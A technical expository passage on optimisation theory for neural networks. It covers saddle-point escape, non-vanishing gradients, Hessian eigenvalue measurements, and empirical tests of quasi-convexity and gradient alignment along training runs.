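The avoidance theorem does not limit how many steps gradient descent may take to escape saddles. One strict saddle usually causes little delay. On x² − y², for example, making the initial y a million times smaller adds only about 34 steps. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a smooth function of d variables on which the delays compound. A run that starts at random in a cube passes close to d saddles in turn. While the run is near one saddle, the variable that must grow for it to escape the next one shrinks. If that variable halves at every step and later grows by half at every step, undoing t steps of shrinkage takes about 1.7t steps. Du and colleagues prove that gradient descent on this function stays at least a fixed distance from every minimum for a number of steps exponential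 in d.

Adding a little noise removes the problem. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin and colleagues (2017) analysed a method that adds a small random vector to the weights when the gradient is small and it has not added one recently. On x² − y², an addition that moves y to 0.001 lets the run leave the saddle within about 18 steps, however small y was before. On Du and colleagues' function, the method almost always gets close to a minimum in a number of steps polynomial in d.

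For smooth functions in general, Jin and colleagues' method is guaranteed to find only a point where the gradient has length at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρε), where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, eigenvalues can be as low as −0.01. The point may therefore be a shallow strict saddle or a non-strict saddle rather than a minimum. The number of steps grows as 1/ε², but only with the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of weights.

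Du and colleagues designed their function to slow gradient descent down, so their theorem is not evidence that networks have such long chains of saddles. But it means that "gradient descent avoids saddles" describes the limit of a run and may not describe the weights after any practical number of steps.

### Non-strict saddles

Gradient descent on x³ + y² converges to the non-strict saddle at the origin from a whole region of starting points, so no theorem could show that gradient descent avoids every non-strict saddle. *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2026) identifies a class of non-strict saddles that can be ruled out for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

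Their method splits the position of a point near the saddle into a distance r and a direction u. Let P be the lowest-order part of the change in loss around the saddle, with degree k, and let p(u) be the value of P at distance 1 in direction u. If P were the whole loss, r would change at the rate

−k·rᵏ⁻¹·p(u),

while u moved downhill on p. The distance shrinks only while p(u) is positive. Once p(u) is negative it stays negative, and the run moves away. A run can therefore reach the saddle only if u settles at a stationary point of p where p is zero or positive. Achour and colleagues call a saddle "weakly strict" if p curves downwards in some direction at every such point, so that u almost always slips off. The saddle is also "tamed" if the stationary points of p are isolated. They prove that the starting points from which gradient flow converges to a tamed, weakly strict saddle have zero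 volume.

The three-weight loss ½(abc − 1)² has such a saddle at the origin, where P is −abc. There are 14 stationary directions. Four have negative p, so they lead away from the saddle. Another four are peaks of p, and the remaining six lie along the axes, where p is zero but lower in some nearby directions. Every other saddle of this loss is strict, so almost every gradient-flow run that converges ends at a global minimum. The saddle of x³ + y² correctly fails the test. Its P is y², which is lowest in the two directions along the x-axis, so u can converge to either one.

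Achour and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds without the "tamed" condition, which can fail even for linear networks. They prove that the point where all weights are zero is weakly strict as long as XYᵀ, the matrix that relates inputs to answers, is not zero. But if a hidden layer has two or more units, rotating those units among themselves leaves P unchanged, so the stationary directions form curves and the saddle is not tamed. For deep linear networks of any realistic width, it is therefore still a conjecture that training avoids this saddle.

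### Gradients that do not vanish

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, tested whether training brings the gradient to zero. They trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after every 30 passes through the data. Within each stage the loss levelled off, but the length of the gradient stayed roughly the same.

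They then kept the learning rate constant for 90 passes. The table gives approximate ranges during training. "Noise" is the typical distance between the gradient of a minibatch and the full gradient.

| Learning rate | Length of the gradient | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 3 to 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 8 to 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 to 2 | 12 to 16 |

Zhang and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the gradient's failure to vanish. The gradient did not shrink in a longer run of 300 passes over the data, which made no clear progress after about 50. The effect was not limited to image classifiers, because the gradient also failed to vanish in Transformer-XL, a language model trained on the Wikipedia text collection WikiText-103. Zhang and colleagues call this model differentiable and conclude that the kinks of ReLU units are not responsible, but Transformer-XL also contains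 ReLU units, so the experiment cannot rule them out. Sampling error was a more serious concern, because estimating the gradient from a sample of the data makes it look too long. On ImageNet, the estimated length fell from 2.68 with the smallest sample to 0.70 with about 164,000 images, but the last three values were 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70, so it was levelling off well above zero.

The exception was a smaller ResNet experiment on CIFAR-10, where the gradient went to zero. That network fitted its training data almost perfectly. With the usual classification loss, a tiny loss on every example implies a tiny gradient if the weights stay bounded. This argument doesn't apply to the large models because they could not fit their data.

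A gradient of length 0.7 refutes the premise that the weights are at a stationary point, but it does not show that they are far from a minimum. Zhang and colleagues roughly estimated the largest curvature on ImageNet at 1,000 or more. If the whole gradient lay along a direction with curvature 1,000, moving the weights by 0.0007 would bring the slope to zero and lower the loss by about 0.00025.

#### A stable loss with moving weights

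Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the distribution of the weights settles down while the weights keep moving. The losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², introduced earlier, show how this can happen. Their average is w² + 1, which is smallest at w = 0. If each step uses one of the two losses at random and η = 0.1, the step replaces w with 0.8w + 0.2 or 0.8w − 0.2. The mean value of w² settles at 1/9, so the average loss levels off at about 1.11, while its gradient keeps a typical size of 2/3.

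Zhang and colleagues prove that, for networks with weight decay, the average change in loss per step tends to zero if the units are suitable and the starting weights are not too large. The theorem holds even if the gradient does not vanish, and it does not establish how good the final loss is.

In the two-loss example, a smaller learning rate produces a smaller gradient, about 0.2 for η = 0.01. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller learning rate produced a larger gradient. They explain this heuristically, with the squared gradient roughly proportional to the product of the learning rate, the curvature and the mean squared minibatch gradient. The curvature is fixed in the example, but the network's curvature and noise both rose when they lowered the learning rate.

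*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) describes four runs that trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate. The weights took very different paths, but test accuracy settled into the same range in all four. So stable test accuracy is no better evidence than stable loss that training has reached a stationary point.

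### Minima at infinity

The usual classification loss may have no stationary point. The earlier example log(1 + e^(−w)) has none, because its slope, −1/(1 + eʷ), never reaches zero, although its size falls below 0.001 once w exceeds about 6.9. Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, gradient descent takes about 10,000 steps to reduce the slope's size to 0.001 and about ten million to reduce it to a millionth, though the loss looks flat on a graph long before then.

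The same is true of any data set that a linear classifier can separate. Let each answer yᵢ be 1 or −1, and suppose that some direction u makes yᵢu · xᵢ positive for every example. The loss is the average of log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)), where mᵢ = yᵢw · xᵢ. Its slope in direction u is

−(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢu · xᵢ/(1 + e^(mᵢ)),

which is negative at every w. The gradient is therefore never zero.

A similar argument covers deep networks with a linear output layer and no weight decay. If the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by slightly more than 1 makes every answer more confident and lowers the loss to first order. The gradient of this loss is therefore not zero, though it may be tiny, so a network with 100% training accuracy is not at a stationary point and cannot be at a minimum.

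Weight decay moves the minimum from infinity to a finite w. Adding 0.0005w² to log(1 + e^(−w)) puts it at about w = 5.2. Label smoothing has a similar effect by setting the target probability slightly below 1. With a target of 0.95, the minimum is at about w = 2.9.

The loss can also approach a poor value along a path to infinity, where the weights grow without limit. Liang, Sun and Srikant (2019), in *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks*, give an example for (xyz − 1)², the loss of a linear network in which every local minimum is global. Along the points (−1/k, √k, 1/k), the loss falls towards 1 as k grows, but never below it. They conclude that escaping saddles is not enough to guarantee convergence. This is logically correct, but gradient flow cannot follow this path because it keeps x² − y² and y² − z² constant. If one weight grew without limit, so would the other two,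 and the loss would rise. Liang and colleagues also describe networks with penalties on the weights for which no path to infinity has a falling loss and every local minimum classifies all the training data correctly. These networks need at least one more unit than there are training examples.

### The edge of stability

Full-batch training has no minibatch noise, but it may still fail to settle. On the parabola ½hx², each step multiplies x by 1 − ηh, so the steps overshoot the minimum by increasing amounts if the curvature h exceeds 2/η, which is 200 for η = 0.01. Zhang and colleagues discuss a 2021 report by Cohen and colleagues that a network's largest Hessian eigenvalue tends to rise during full-batch training until it reaches about 2/η, and then hovers there. In this regime, which Cohen and colleagues named the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls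 over longer periods. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) links the rise in curvature to growth in the weights.

Lee and colleagues' theorem requires curvature below 1/η. At the edge of stability, the curvature is about twice that limit, so the theorem does not apply. Musat and Boumal's version does, at least for smooth units. It covers any stationary point from which small deviations grow, including a minimum with curvature above 2/η. For almost every learning rate, gradient descent therefore avoids these overly sharp minima for the same reason that it avoids strict saddles, and a run may be right next to such a minimum and still be unable to converge to it.

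### Runs that end on a schedule

In language-model pretraining, developers usually choose the amount of data in advance and lower the learning rate towards zero by the end of the run. The weights then stop moving whether or not the gradient is zero. For example, on the loss −x, which has slope −1 everywhere, learning rates of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on move x by only 1 in total. Chandramoorthy and colleagues warn that a rapidly vanishing learning rate can force convergence to arbitrary points. Musat and Boumal cite a theorem on avoiding saddles that allows the learning rate to shrink no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number, so that the rates still add up to infinity.

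Some researchers picture the loss in pretraining as a river valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downstream. A simple version is

50y² − 0.1x,

where y is the position across the valley and x the position along it. Suppose that minibatch noise in the y direction has a standard deviation of 10 and that η = 0.001. Bouncing between the sides then adds about 0.026 to the average loss. Lowering the learning rate to zero removes this excess, so the loss drops and then levels off, much as it would on arrival at a minimum. But the floor still has a slope of 0.1, and a longer run would have continued downstream. This function has no stationary point at all.

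One Transformer-XL run used a schedule of this kind, with the learning rate falling from 0.00025 along a cosine curve. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient did not vanish in this run either. We cannot tell from the gradient's length how much of it points across the valley and how much along the floor, so the measurement is compatible with the river-valley picture but does not confirm it.

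### Negative eigenvalues at the end of training

Researchers have also calculated the Hessian at the end of training, often to learn whether the weights are at a minimum. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) computed it exactly for small networks, including one with about 5,000 weights. Most eigenvalues were close to zero, and a few were large and positive. Some were still negative long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully, though they were much smaller in magnitude than the large positive ones. The gradient was small but not zero to machine precision.

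Other studies show a similar pattern. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports that in a network with 386 weights, trained to classify handwritten digits, most eigenvalues were near zero or slightly negative, while the largest was about 6. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (Gabdullin, 2025) reports mainly positive eigenvalues across many optimisers and data sets, and traces the mainly negative cases to outside manipulation of the gradient. Few studies give exact counts, but in the experiments by Choromanska and colleagues described earlier, either none or about 1% of the eigenvalues were negative.

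#### Saddle or unfinished descent

A negative eigenvalue proves that a point is not a minimum, but the point is a saddle only if its gradient is zero. A run that has not quite reached the floor of a valley can also have negative eigenvalues. An example is the loss

½x²(2 − y²).

For y between −1 and 1, every point with x = 0 is a local minimum with zero loss, and these points form the floor of a valley. At (0.1, 0), just off the floor, the loss is 0.01 and the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −0.01. The negative eigenvalue appears even though there is no saddle nearby, because the valley gets wider on either side of y = 0. It vanishes when x reaches zero.

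The effect can be stronger if the set of minima is curved. For the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)², the point (1.01, 1.01) is about 0.014 from a global minimum and has a loss of 0.0002. The Hessian there has an eigenvalue of −0.02, about 100 times the loss in magnitude.

Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*, tested whether negative eigenvalues appear because training has not quite reached a minimum. If so, they reasoned, the sum of the negative eigenvalues should be proportional to the training loss. They trained a network with 6,220 weights on 500 images of digits, using label smoothing so that a true minimum existed. After 10,000 passes of full-batch gradient descent, they continued training with various batch sizes and learning rates, which made the loss settle at different levels. The sum of the negative eigenvalues, plotted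 against the loss, lay close to a straight line that passed almost exactly through the origin. At a true saddle, the negative eigenvalues would remain as the loss approached its value at the saddle.

This is good evidence that descent was unfinished in one small network that could fit its data, but it does not extend to models that cannot fit theirs, such as those in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. Wei and Schwab also reported long paths of connected "minima" in larger networks on CIFAR-10, but there they called any point with a training loss below about 0.005 a minimum.

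In *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019) measured how far the loss could still fall along individual eigenvectors of the Hessian. In a network with 3.3 million weights, the largest decreases were in directions of negative curvature, and the possible decrease in those directions stayed about the same throughout training. They concluded that current optimisers make poor use of these directions. The negative curvature was also very local. A parabola fitted to the loss at one point was accurate only for short moves, and a direction with negative curvature at one step often had positive curvature at others. Negative eigenvalues therefore indicate that the loss can fall further, but their size is a poor predictor of how far.

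#### Estimation error

For large networks, some computed negative eigenvalues may be artefacts, and real ones may be missed. Alain and colleagues could compute only the eigenvalues largest in absolute value. Their results leave out more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues, all close to zero, where the sign matters most for the second-order test. To save computation, they also used only part of the training set, and the Hessian of the loss on part of the data can have negative eigenvalues even where the Hessian of the full loss has none.

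Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, used the full training set to estimate the distribution of all the Hessian's eigenvalues in networks with more than ten million weights. Their method multiplies the Hessian by random vectors, without storing the matrix, and returns a smooth curve. On a network with 15,910 weights, where they could calculate the exact eigenvalues, the total area between the estimated and exact curves was only 0.0012.

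That is accurate enough to show the overall shape, but not to classify a point. The smoothing blurs each eigenvalue by about 0.003, so it cannot separate −0.001 from 0.001. A single negative eigenvalue also makes a stationary point a strict saddle rather than a possible minimum, but one among ten million is too small a share to see.

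## Whether quasi-convex conditions hold along training paths

Researchers have measured the curvature around the weights that a training run visits, which bears on whether the loss is quasi-convex near them. They have also measured whether the gradient at each visited point leads towards the run's final weights. Writers cite both measurements as evidence that network losses are simple in the regions that training passes through.

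If the loss at the end point z is no higher than at a visited point w, the gradient inequality means that a negative value of ∇L(w) · (w − z) rules out quasi-convexity on every convex region containing both points. A positive value does not settle whether the loss is quasi-convex there, and it gives no information about curvature in a ball around w.

### Curvature around the visited weights

If the Hessian has two negative eigenvalues at a point on the training path, the loss is not quasi-convex on any ball around that point. Alain and colleagues followed several directions of negative curvature through training, so their network's loss was not quasi-convex around any point where at least two of these were present at once. This applies only to the loss on the part of the training set that they used.

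In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, David Yunis tracked the ratio of the smallest Hessian eigenvalue to the largest in two small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and in a network with sine units that learned to reproduce an audio recording. The ratio was almost always negative but close to zero, which Yunis takes to mean that the non-convexity is unimportant.

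Small negative eigenvalues may be negligible for the speed of training. If the loss has curvature −0.01 along a contour, a point on it is higher than its two neighbours at distance 0.1 by only about ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005. A difference this small will hardly slow an optimiser down. But anyone inferring a minimum cannot neglect a negative eigenvalue, however small.

The ratio does not reveal how many eigenvalues are negative, and one alone may be compatible with quasi-convexity if the gradient is not zero. The gradient can settle such cases. Suppose the Hessian at w has an eigenvalue −a, with a > 0, and another eigenvalue λ ≥ 0. Let g₁ and g₂ be the components of the gradient along their unit eigenvectors u₁ and u₂. The direction d = g₂u₁ − g₁u₂ is orthogonal to the gradient, and the curvature along it is

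dᵀHd = λg₁² − ag₂².

If this is negative for any choice of u₂, the loss is not quasi-convex near w. For example, with a = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, quasi-convexity requires g₂ to be at most a tenth of g₁ in size. Most eigenvalues of a network's Hessian are close to zero, so the requirement is demanding even when only one eigenvalue is negative, because the gradient's components along nearly all of those near-zero directions would have to be small compared with g₁.

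ReLU networks offer a test that needs no Hessian at all. As shown earlier, the loss without weight decay is not quasi-convex near w if u · ∇ᵤL + v · ∇ᵥL is positive for some hidden unit with incoming weights u and outgoing weights v. A step of full-batch gradient descent changes the sum of the squares of those weights by

−2η(u · ∇ᵤL + v · ∇ᵥL) + η²(‖∇ᵤL‖² + ‖∇ᵥL‖²).

The last term is never negative, so the sum can fall only if the first bracket is positive. If a unit's weights shrink in this sense in even one step, the loss was not quasi-convex near the step's starting point.

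#### Straight lines between nearby weights

At various stages of training, Yunis tested convexity along the line between two alternative updates, computed from the same weights with different minibatches. The loss at the midpoint was lower than the average loss at the two ends with probability close to 1 throughout training.

This result is compatible with many negative eigenvalues. If d is the difference between the two updated sets of weights, the loss at their midpoint is lower than the average of their losses by about ⅛dᵀHd. Suppose that 1% of d's squared length lies in a direction with curvature 100, and the other 99% in directions with curvature −0.1. Then dᵀHd is 1 − 0.099 = 0.901 times the squared length of d, which is positive even though the curvature is negative in all but one of these directions.

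Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, compared consecutive weights in a run. They computed

L(wₜ) − L(wₜ₋₁) − ∇L(wₜ) · (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

on the current minibatch, which for a convex loss is never positive. Averaged over many steps, it was consistently negative for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and for the language model GPT-2. It kept changing sign for BERT, another language model, and was positive throughout training on ImageNet.

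A positive value refutes convexity but not quasi-convexity. For example, log(1 + x²) is quasi-convex, yet a step from 3 to 2 gives 1.609 − 2.303 + 0.8, or about 0.107. A negative value is only weak evidence for quasi-convexity, because it concerns a single line. The ImageNet result therefore does not rule out quasi-convexity, and the CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 results do not establish it.

Tran and colleagues also measured the slope of the loss at the new weights, in the direction of the step just taken. The slope was positive on average in nearly all their deep-learning runs, so a typical step ended where the loss was rising again. They suggest that the weights bounce between the walls of a narrow ravine, which can happen whether or not the ravine is convex.

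#### Averages of several trained networks

Over longer distances, the evidence is mixed. Yunis partly trained a network, split the run into many branches that trained on the data in different orders, and took random weighted averages of the branches' end points (their final weights). If the split came late enough, nearly every average had a lower training loss than the nearest end point, while random perturbations of the end points almost always raised the loss. The branches ended about as far from each other as they had travelled, so the result does not come from examining only a tiny region.

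Quasi-convexity requires the loss at such averages to be no higher than the highest loss among the points averaged, and these networks easily meet that requirement. But the branches are only a sample of the low-loss points nearby. Rescaling a ReLU unit produces others, and the average of two rescaled copies of a minimum has a higher loss. Yunis also cites work in which the training loss rose sharply along the straight line between the weights early in training and the final weights. If a loss rises and then falls along such a line, it is not quasi-convex on any convex region containing the line.

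### Whether gradients point towards the end of the run

Claims that gradients lead in a consistent direction predate these measurements. In 2018, Kleinberg, Li and Yuan reported that network losses often have a local "one-point convexity", meaning that the downhill direction points at least partly towards a single fixed point. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues argued that stochastic gradient descent follows a "star-convex path" to a global minimum.

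Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023), in *No Wrong Turns*, made the most extensive measurements. They trained each network twice, with the same initial weights and the same sequence of minibatches. The first run supplied the final weights z. During the second, they computed the cosine of the angle between each minibatch gradient and w − z, where w is the current weights. A positive cosine means a small enough step against that gradient moves the weights closer to z.

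| Data and network | Cosine during training |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | never negative, mostly 0.0075 to 0.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | negative on a few steps, above 0.0018 for most of training |
| WikiText-2, transformer | never negative, above 0.05 after the second pass through the data |

The negative values on ImageNet occurred during the first pass and towards the end. Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that training trajectories "never take a wrong turn". However, the cosines are small. A cosine of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of 89.4°, so such a gradient is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the end point.

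#### What a positive cosine means for SLQC

A positive cosine for the full gradient is enough for SLQC to hold at that point. If the cosine at w is c and the distance to z is D, the direction clause holds for every ratio ε/κ up to cD. With c = 0.01 and D = 10, for example, it holds for a ball of radius 0.1 around z. If the cosine stays the same as the run approaches z, the ball's radius shrinks in proportion to D.

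The cosine also limits how fast a run can approach z. The best step along the negative gradient multiplies the distance to z by √(1 − c²). Halving the distance takes about 13,900 such steps at c = 0.01 and about 550 at c = 0.05.

Hazan and colleagues' convergence proof uses SLQC only at the points visited, which is where these measurements are taken. The proof shows that the run comes within ε of the loss at z. If z is the end of the same run, we already know that the run reaches that loss. Showing that the final loss is nearly optimal requires separate evidence that z has nearly the lowest loss.

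### Measurements that disagree

In the July 2024 version of their paper, Tran and colleagues calculated a related quantity, the convexity ratio. It is the sum of ∇L(wₜ) · (wₜ − z) over the run divided by the sum of L(wₜ) − L(z), with both sums computed on the full training set or a very large batch. The ratio is at least 1 if the loss is convex, and at least γ if quasar-convexity with constant γ and target z holds at every visited point.

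On CIFAR-10 the ratio stayed above 0.5 with ordinary momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to each new one. It was higher still with AdamW, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. For BERT the ratio was between 0.1 and 1. Tran and colleagues note that the usual convergence arguments for convex losses still work at a ratio of 0.1, with bounds ten times worse. But for GPT-2 the ratio was negative with both optimisers, and Tran and colleagues report a similar lack of convexity on ImageNet.

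Because the ratio combines all the steps, it can be positive even if the negative gradient points away from z at some of them. A negative value is more conclusive. If the ratio is negative and the loss was on average higher than at z, then ∇L(wₜ) · (wₜ − z) must have been negative at some visited point. Unless that point had a lower loss than z, the loss is not quasi-convex on any convex region containing both points.

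In *Loss landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024) trained a three-layer LSTM, an older type of network for processing text, on two text collections, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. During the first part of training, the negative of the full gradient pointed away from the final weights, which is incompatible with the aiming condition if those weights are the nearest minimum.

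They also estimated μ, the constant in the PL condition, from the same runs. The largest value consistent with the measurements was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Even with μ = 10⁻⁷ and a gradient that changes at a rate of at most 1, the condition guarantees so little progress per step that halving the gap in loss could take seven million steps. A PL condition with such a small constant does not explain why training worked.

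In the simpler problem of learning which side of a plane each example lies on, the gradient fell to zero while the loss was still large. This rules out any positive PL constant.

#### Whether the choice of end point explains the conflict

The choice of reference point can change the sign of the cosine between the downhill direction and the direction to that point. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are global minima. At (0.5, 0.5), the gradient is (−0.375, −0.375), so the downhill direction points straight at (1, 1), giving a cosine of 1, and straight away from (−1, −1), giving a cosine of −1. Larger networks have many more equivalent minima, because swapping hidden units does not change the outputs.

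Guille-Escuret and colleagues took z from an identical run, so the measured path ended at z. Tran and colleagues took it from "a previous training run" without stating that the two runs had the same seed. If the seeds differed, the gradients may have led consistently to one low-loss point while Tran and colleagues computed the ratio for another. This could explain the disagreement on ImageNet. Even then, the GPT-2 run would not be an example of quasi-convexity, which requires the gradient condition to hold for every lower-loss point in the region, not just the run's own end point.

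The same explanation does not work for the LSTM. Islamov and colleagues also used the final weights of the run itself, and repeated runs with the same seed to collect their measurements. They tested the LSTM on WikiText-2, the same data set on which a transformer gave consistently positive cosines. The network and the training settings are therefore more likely causes of the difference than the end point. The published results on CIFAR-10 are all positive, so they do not conflict.

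### Why a run tends to point towards its own end

Some alignment follows from arithmetic alone. Consider plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η and final weights z = w_T. Since wₜ₊₁ − z = wₜ − z − η∇L(wₜ), expanding the square gives

2η∇L(wₜ) · (wₜ − z) = ‖wₜ − z‖² − ‖wₜ₊₁ − z‖² + η²‖∇L(wₜ)‖².

When we add this up over the run, all the squared distances cancel except the first one:

2η Σₜ ∇L(wₜ) · (wₜ − z) = ‖w₀ − z‖² + η² Σₜ ‖∇L(wₜ)‖².

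The right side is positive for any loss, unless the weights never move. The gradients of every such run therefore point towards its end on average, even on the loss −x, which has no minimum. The same identity holds for minibatch gradients if they determine the steps.

Tran and colleagues could obtain a negative sum because their set-up departs from these assumptions. They used momentum or AdamW, weight decay and changing learning rates. They also evaluated the gradient on more data than each step used, and z may have come from a different run. The identity also allows negative values on individual steps, as in the LSTM.

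#### The random-walk objection

Guille-Escuret and colleagues raise the objection to their own method that even a random walk with no preferred direction tends to step toward its own end point. Suppose each step has the same length and a random direction, in a space with many more dimensions than steps. The steps are then nearly orthogonal, so when n steps remain, the end point is about √n step lengths away. About one step length of that displacement lies along the next step, so the cosine between the next step and the direction to the end point is about 1/√n.

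Minibatch noise has the same effect. The random part of a minibatch gradient moves the weights and so helps determine their final position, z. When researchers later compare that same gradient with the direction to z, some of the agreement comes from this influence.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 190 passes in batches of 256 take about 37,000 steps. On ImageNet, 180 passes take about 900,000 steps. The WikiText-2 run made 20 passes in batches of 32, which also took about 37,000 steps if each sequence had 35 tokens, the default in the PyTorch example code that the researchers adapted.

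| Run | Random walk, at the start | Random walk, halfway | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0052 | 0.0073 | mostly 0.0075 to 0.02 |
| ImageNet | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | above 0.0018 for most of training |
| WikiText-2 | 0.0052 | 0.0073 | above 0.05 after the second pass |

At the start of training on WikiText-2, the measured cosine is roughly ten times what a random walk would produce, so this run shows real alignment. The CIFAR-10 values are much closer to those of a random walk. With a tenth of the steps left, a random walk would have a cosine of 0.016, which is within the measured range.

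For ImageNet, the table understates the random walk's cosine because the learning rate followed a cosine schedule. Shrinking steps make the remaining distance shorter relative to the current step, which raises the cosine. If the gradients were random and kept the same length, the cosine would start at about 0.0017 and reach 0.003 halfway through training. A measured value above 0.0018 is therefore not evidence of a consistent direction.

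The absence of negative cosines on CIFAR-10 does not by itself show that the run had an underlying direction, because a random walk could also produce uniformly positive cosines. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. In a random walk with that many dimensions and 37,000 steps, each step makes a positive contribution to its own cosine, and its chance overlap with all the other steps is typically only about 6% as large. A negative value would therefore be extraordinarily unlikely. Real minibatch noise is concentrated in fewer directions, which makes negative values more likely than in this random walk.

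#### The authors' reply

Guille-Escuret and colleagues answer that the cosine of a random walk rises steadily, doubling by three quarters of the way through, while the cosine in their networks stays roughly constant for most of training. This reply is fair for CIFAR-10 and WikiText-2 but weaker for ImageNet, where they describe the cosine as rising throughout training, and sharply towards the end.

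They also varied the length of the CIFAR-10 run from 100 to 280 passes. If training were a random walk, the cosine at the start of the longest run would be smaller than at the start of the shortest by a factor of about 1.7. The cosines were similar across run lengths until the runs neared their ends, which suggests that noise is not the whole explanation.

They also tested the method on two artificial problems, one convex but very noisy and one noise-free but highly non-convex. Both produced negative cosines, so the method does not make every cosine positive. We would expect this, because the identity above constrains only the sum.

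They also found that the cosine seemed to grow with the square root of the batch size, which could happen with either a consistent direction or a random walk. Larger batches would average out noise around a consistent direction. Doubling the batch size also halves the number of steps in a run of fixed length, which raises a random walk's cosine by the same factor, √2.

Computing each cosine with a fresh minibatch that was not used in the step would remove the correlation caused by the same noise appearing in both the gradient and the step. Tran and colleagues and Islamov and colleagues used the full gradient, which also removes this correlation, so their measurements are less vulnerable to the objection.

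### A condition that allows saddles

Having found runs that violate the aiming and PL conditions, Islamov and colleagues propose a weaker one. Let Lᵢ be the loss on example i, Lᵢ* its lowest possible value, and π(w) a global minimum of the average loss L nearest to w. The α-β-condition requires, for some α > β > 0 and every example,

∇Lᵢ(w) · (w − π(w)) ≥ α(Lᵢ(w) − Lᵢ(π(w))) − β(Lᵢ(w) − Lᵢ*).

The last term lowers the requirement, so the gradient on an example may lead away from π(w).

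To see what this implies at a stationary point, average the inequality over the examples. The left side becomes zero. Let σ² be the gap between the lowest average loss L* and the average of the Lᵢ*, which measures how far the examples conflict. Rearranging gives

L(w) − L* ≤ βσ²/(α − β).

As with SLQC, a stationary point may therefore be a saddle or a poor local minimum, as long as its loss is within this band. Islamov and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent approaches the lowest loss up to an error term of the same form, which does not vanish as the learning rate shrinks.

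If some choice of weights fits every example perfectly, σ² is zero and the condition rules out saddles and all other stationary points except global minima. The two-weight network with one example violates the condition because it has a saddle at the origin.

#### How much the condition restricts

One of Islamov and colleagues' examples with a saddle is the average of

1 − e^(−x² − y²) and 1 − e^(−(x − 2)² − (y − 2)²).

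The function has minima very close to (0, 0) and (2, 2), and a strict saddle halfway between them, where the Hessian has eigenvalues of about 0.27 and −0.81. The condition has been proved to hold for some α with β = α − 8.

The condition holds on the whole plane, but only with constants that make its guarantee uninformative. Far from the origin, both functions are almost flat and close to 1, so the left side of the inequality is nearly zero. At the minimum near (2, 2), the second function is only about 9 × 10⁻⁷. The right side is therefore no greater than zero far out in that direction only if α − β is at most about 9 × 10⁻⁷ times α. With α − β = 8, α must be at least about nine million. The bound on the loss of a stationary point is then more than 500,000, although this function never exceeds 1.

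A similar difficulty affects the tests on networks. Islamov and colleagues trained each network twice with the same seed, used the final weights as π(w), and looked for constants α and β that satisfied the inequality at every step, with α at least 0.1 above β. They found such constants for image classifiers, for language models with 70 million and 160 million weights, and for the LSTM that had violated the aiming condition.

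They took Lᵢ* to be zero. With α = β + 0.1, the right side is then 0.1Lᵢ(w) − αLᵢ(z), where z is the final point. If the final loss is positive on every minibatch, we can make the right side as negative as we like by increasing α. Any run of finite length therefore satisfies the condition for some pair of constants, whatever its gradients are.

The informative result is how small the constants can be, because the bound on the loss at a stationary point tightens as β shrinks relative to α − β. Islamov and colleagues found that smaller constants sufficed for deeper networks and larger batches. But even modest constants can leave the bound loose. If β = 1, α = 1.1 and every Lᵢ* is zero, a stationary point may have a loss up to 11 times the lowest one.

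### From alignment to a minimum

Even perfect alignment on every step does not show that a run has reached a minimum. On

½x² − ½y²,

gradient descent from (1, 0) with a learning rate below 1 moves straight along the x-axis and converges to the saddle at the origin. The gradient at (x, 0) is (x, 0), so its cosine with the direction from the end point is exactly 1 throughout. If we take the saddle's loss of zero as the lowest value, the restricted secant inequality and the PL condition also hold at every visited point, both with μ = 1. None of these measurements reveals that the loss is lower at (0, 0.1).

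A run that starts just off the x-axis eventually escapes the saddle, but it can give the same impression if it stops early, near the saddle. Both x and y will then have moved towards their final values on every step, so every cosine is positive.

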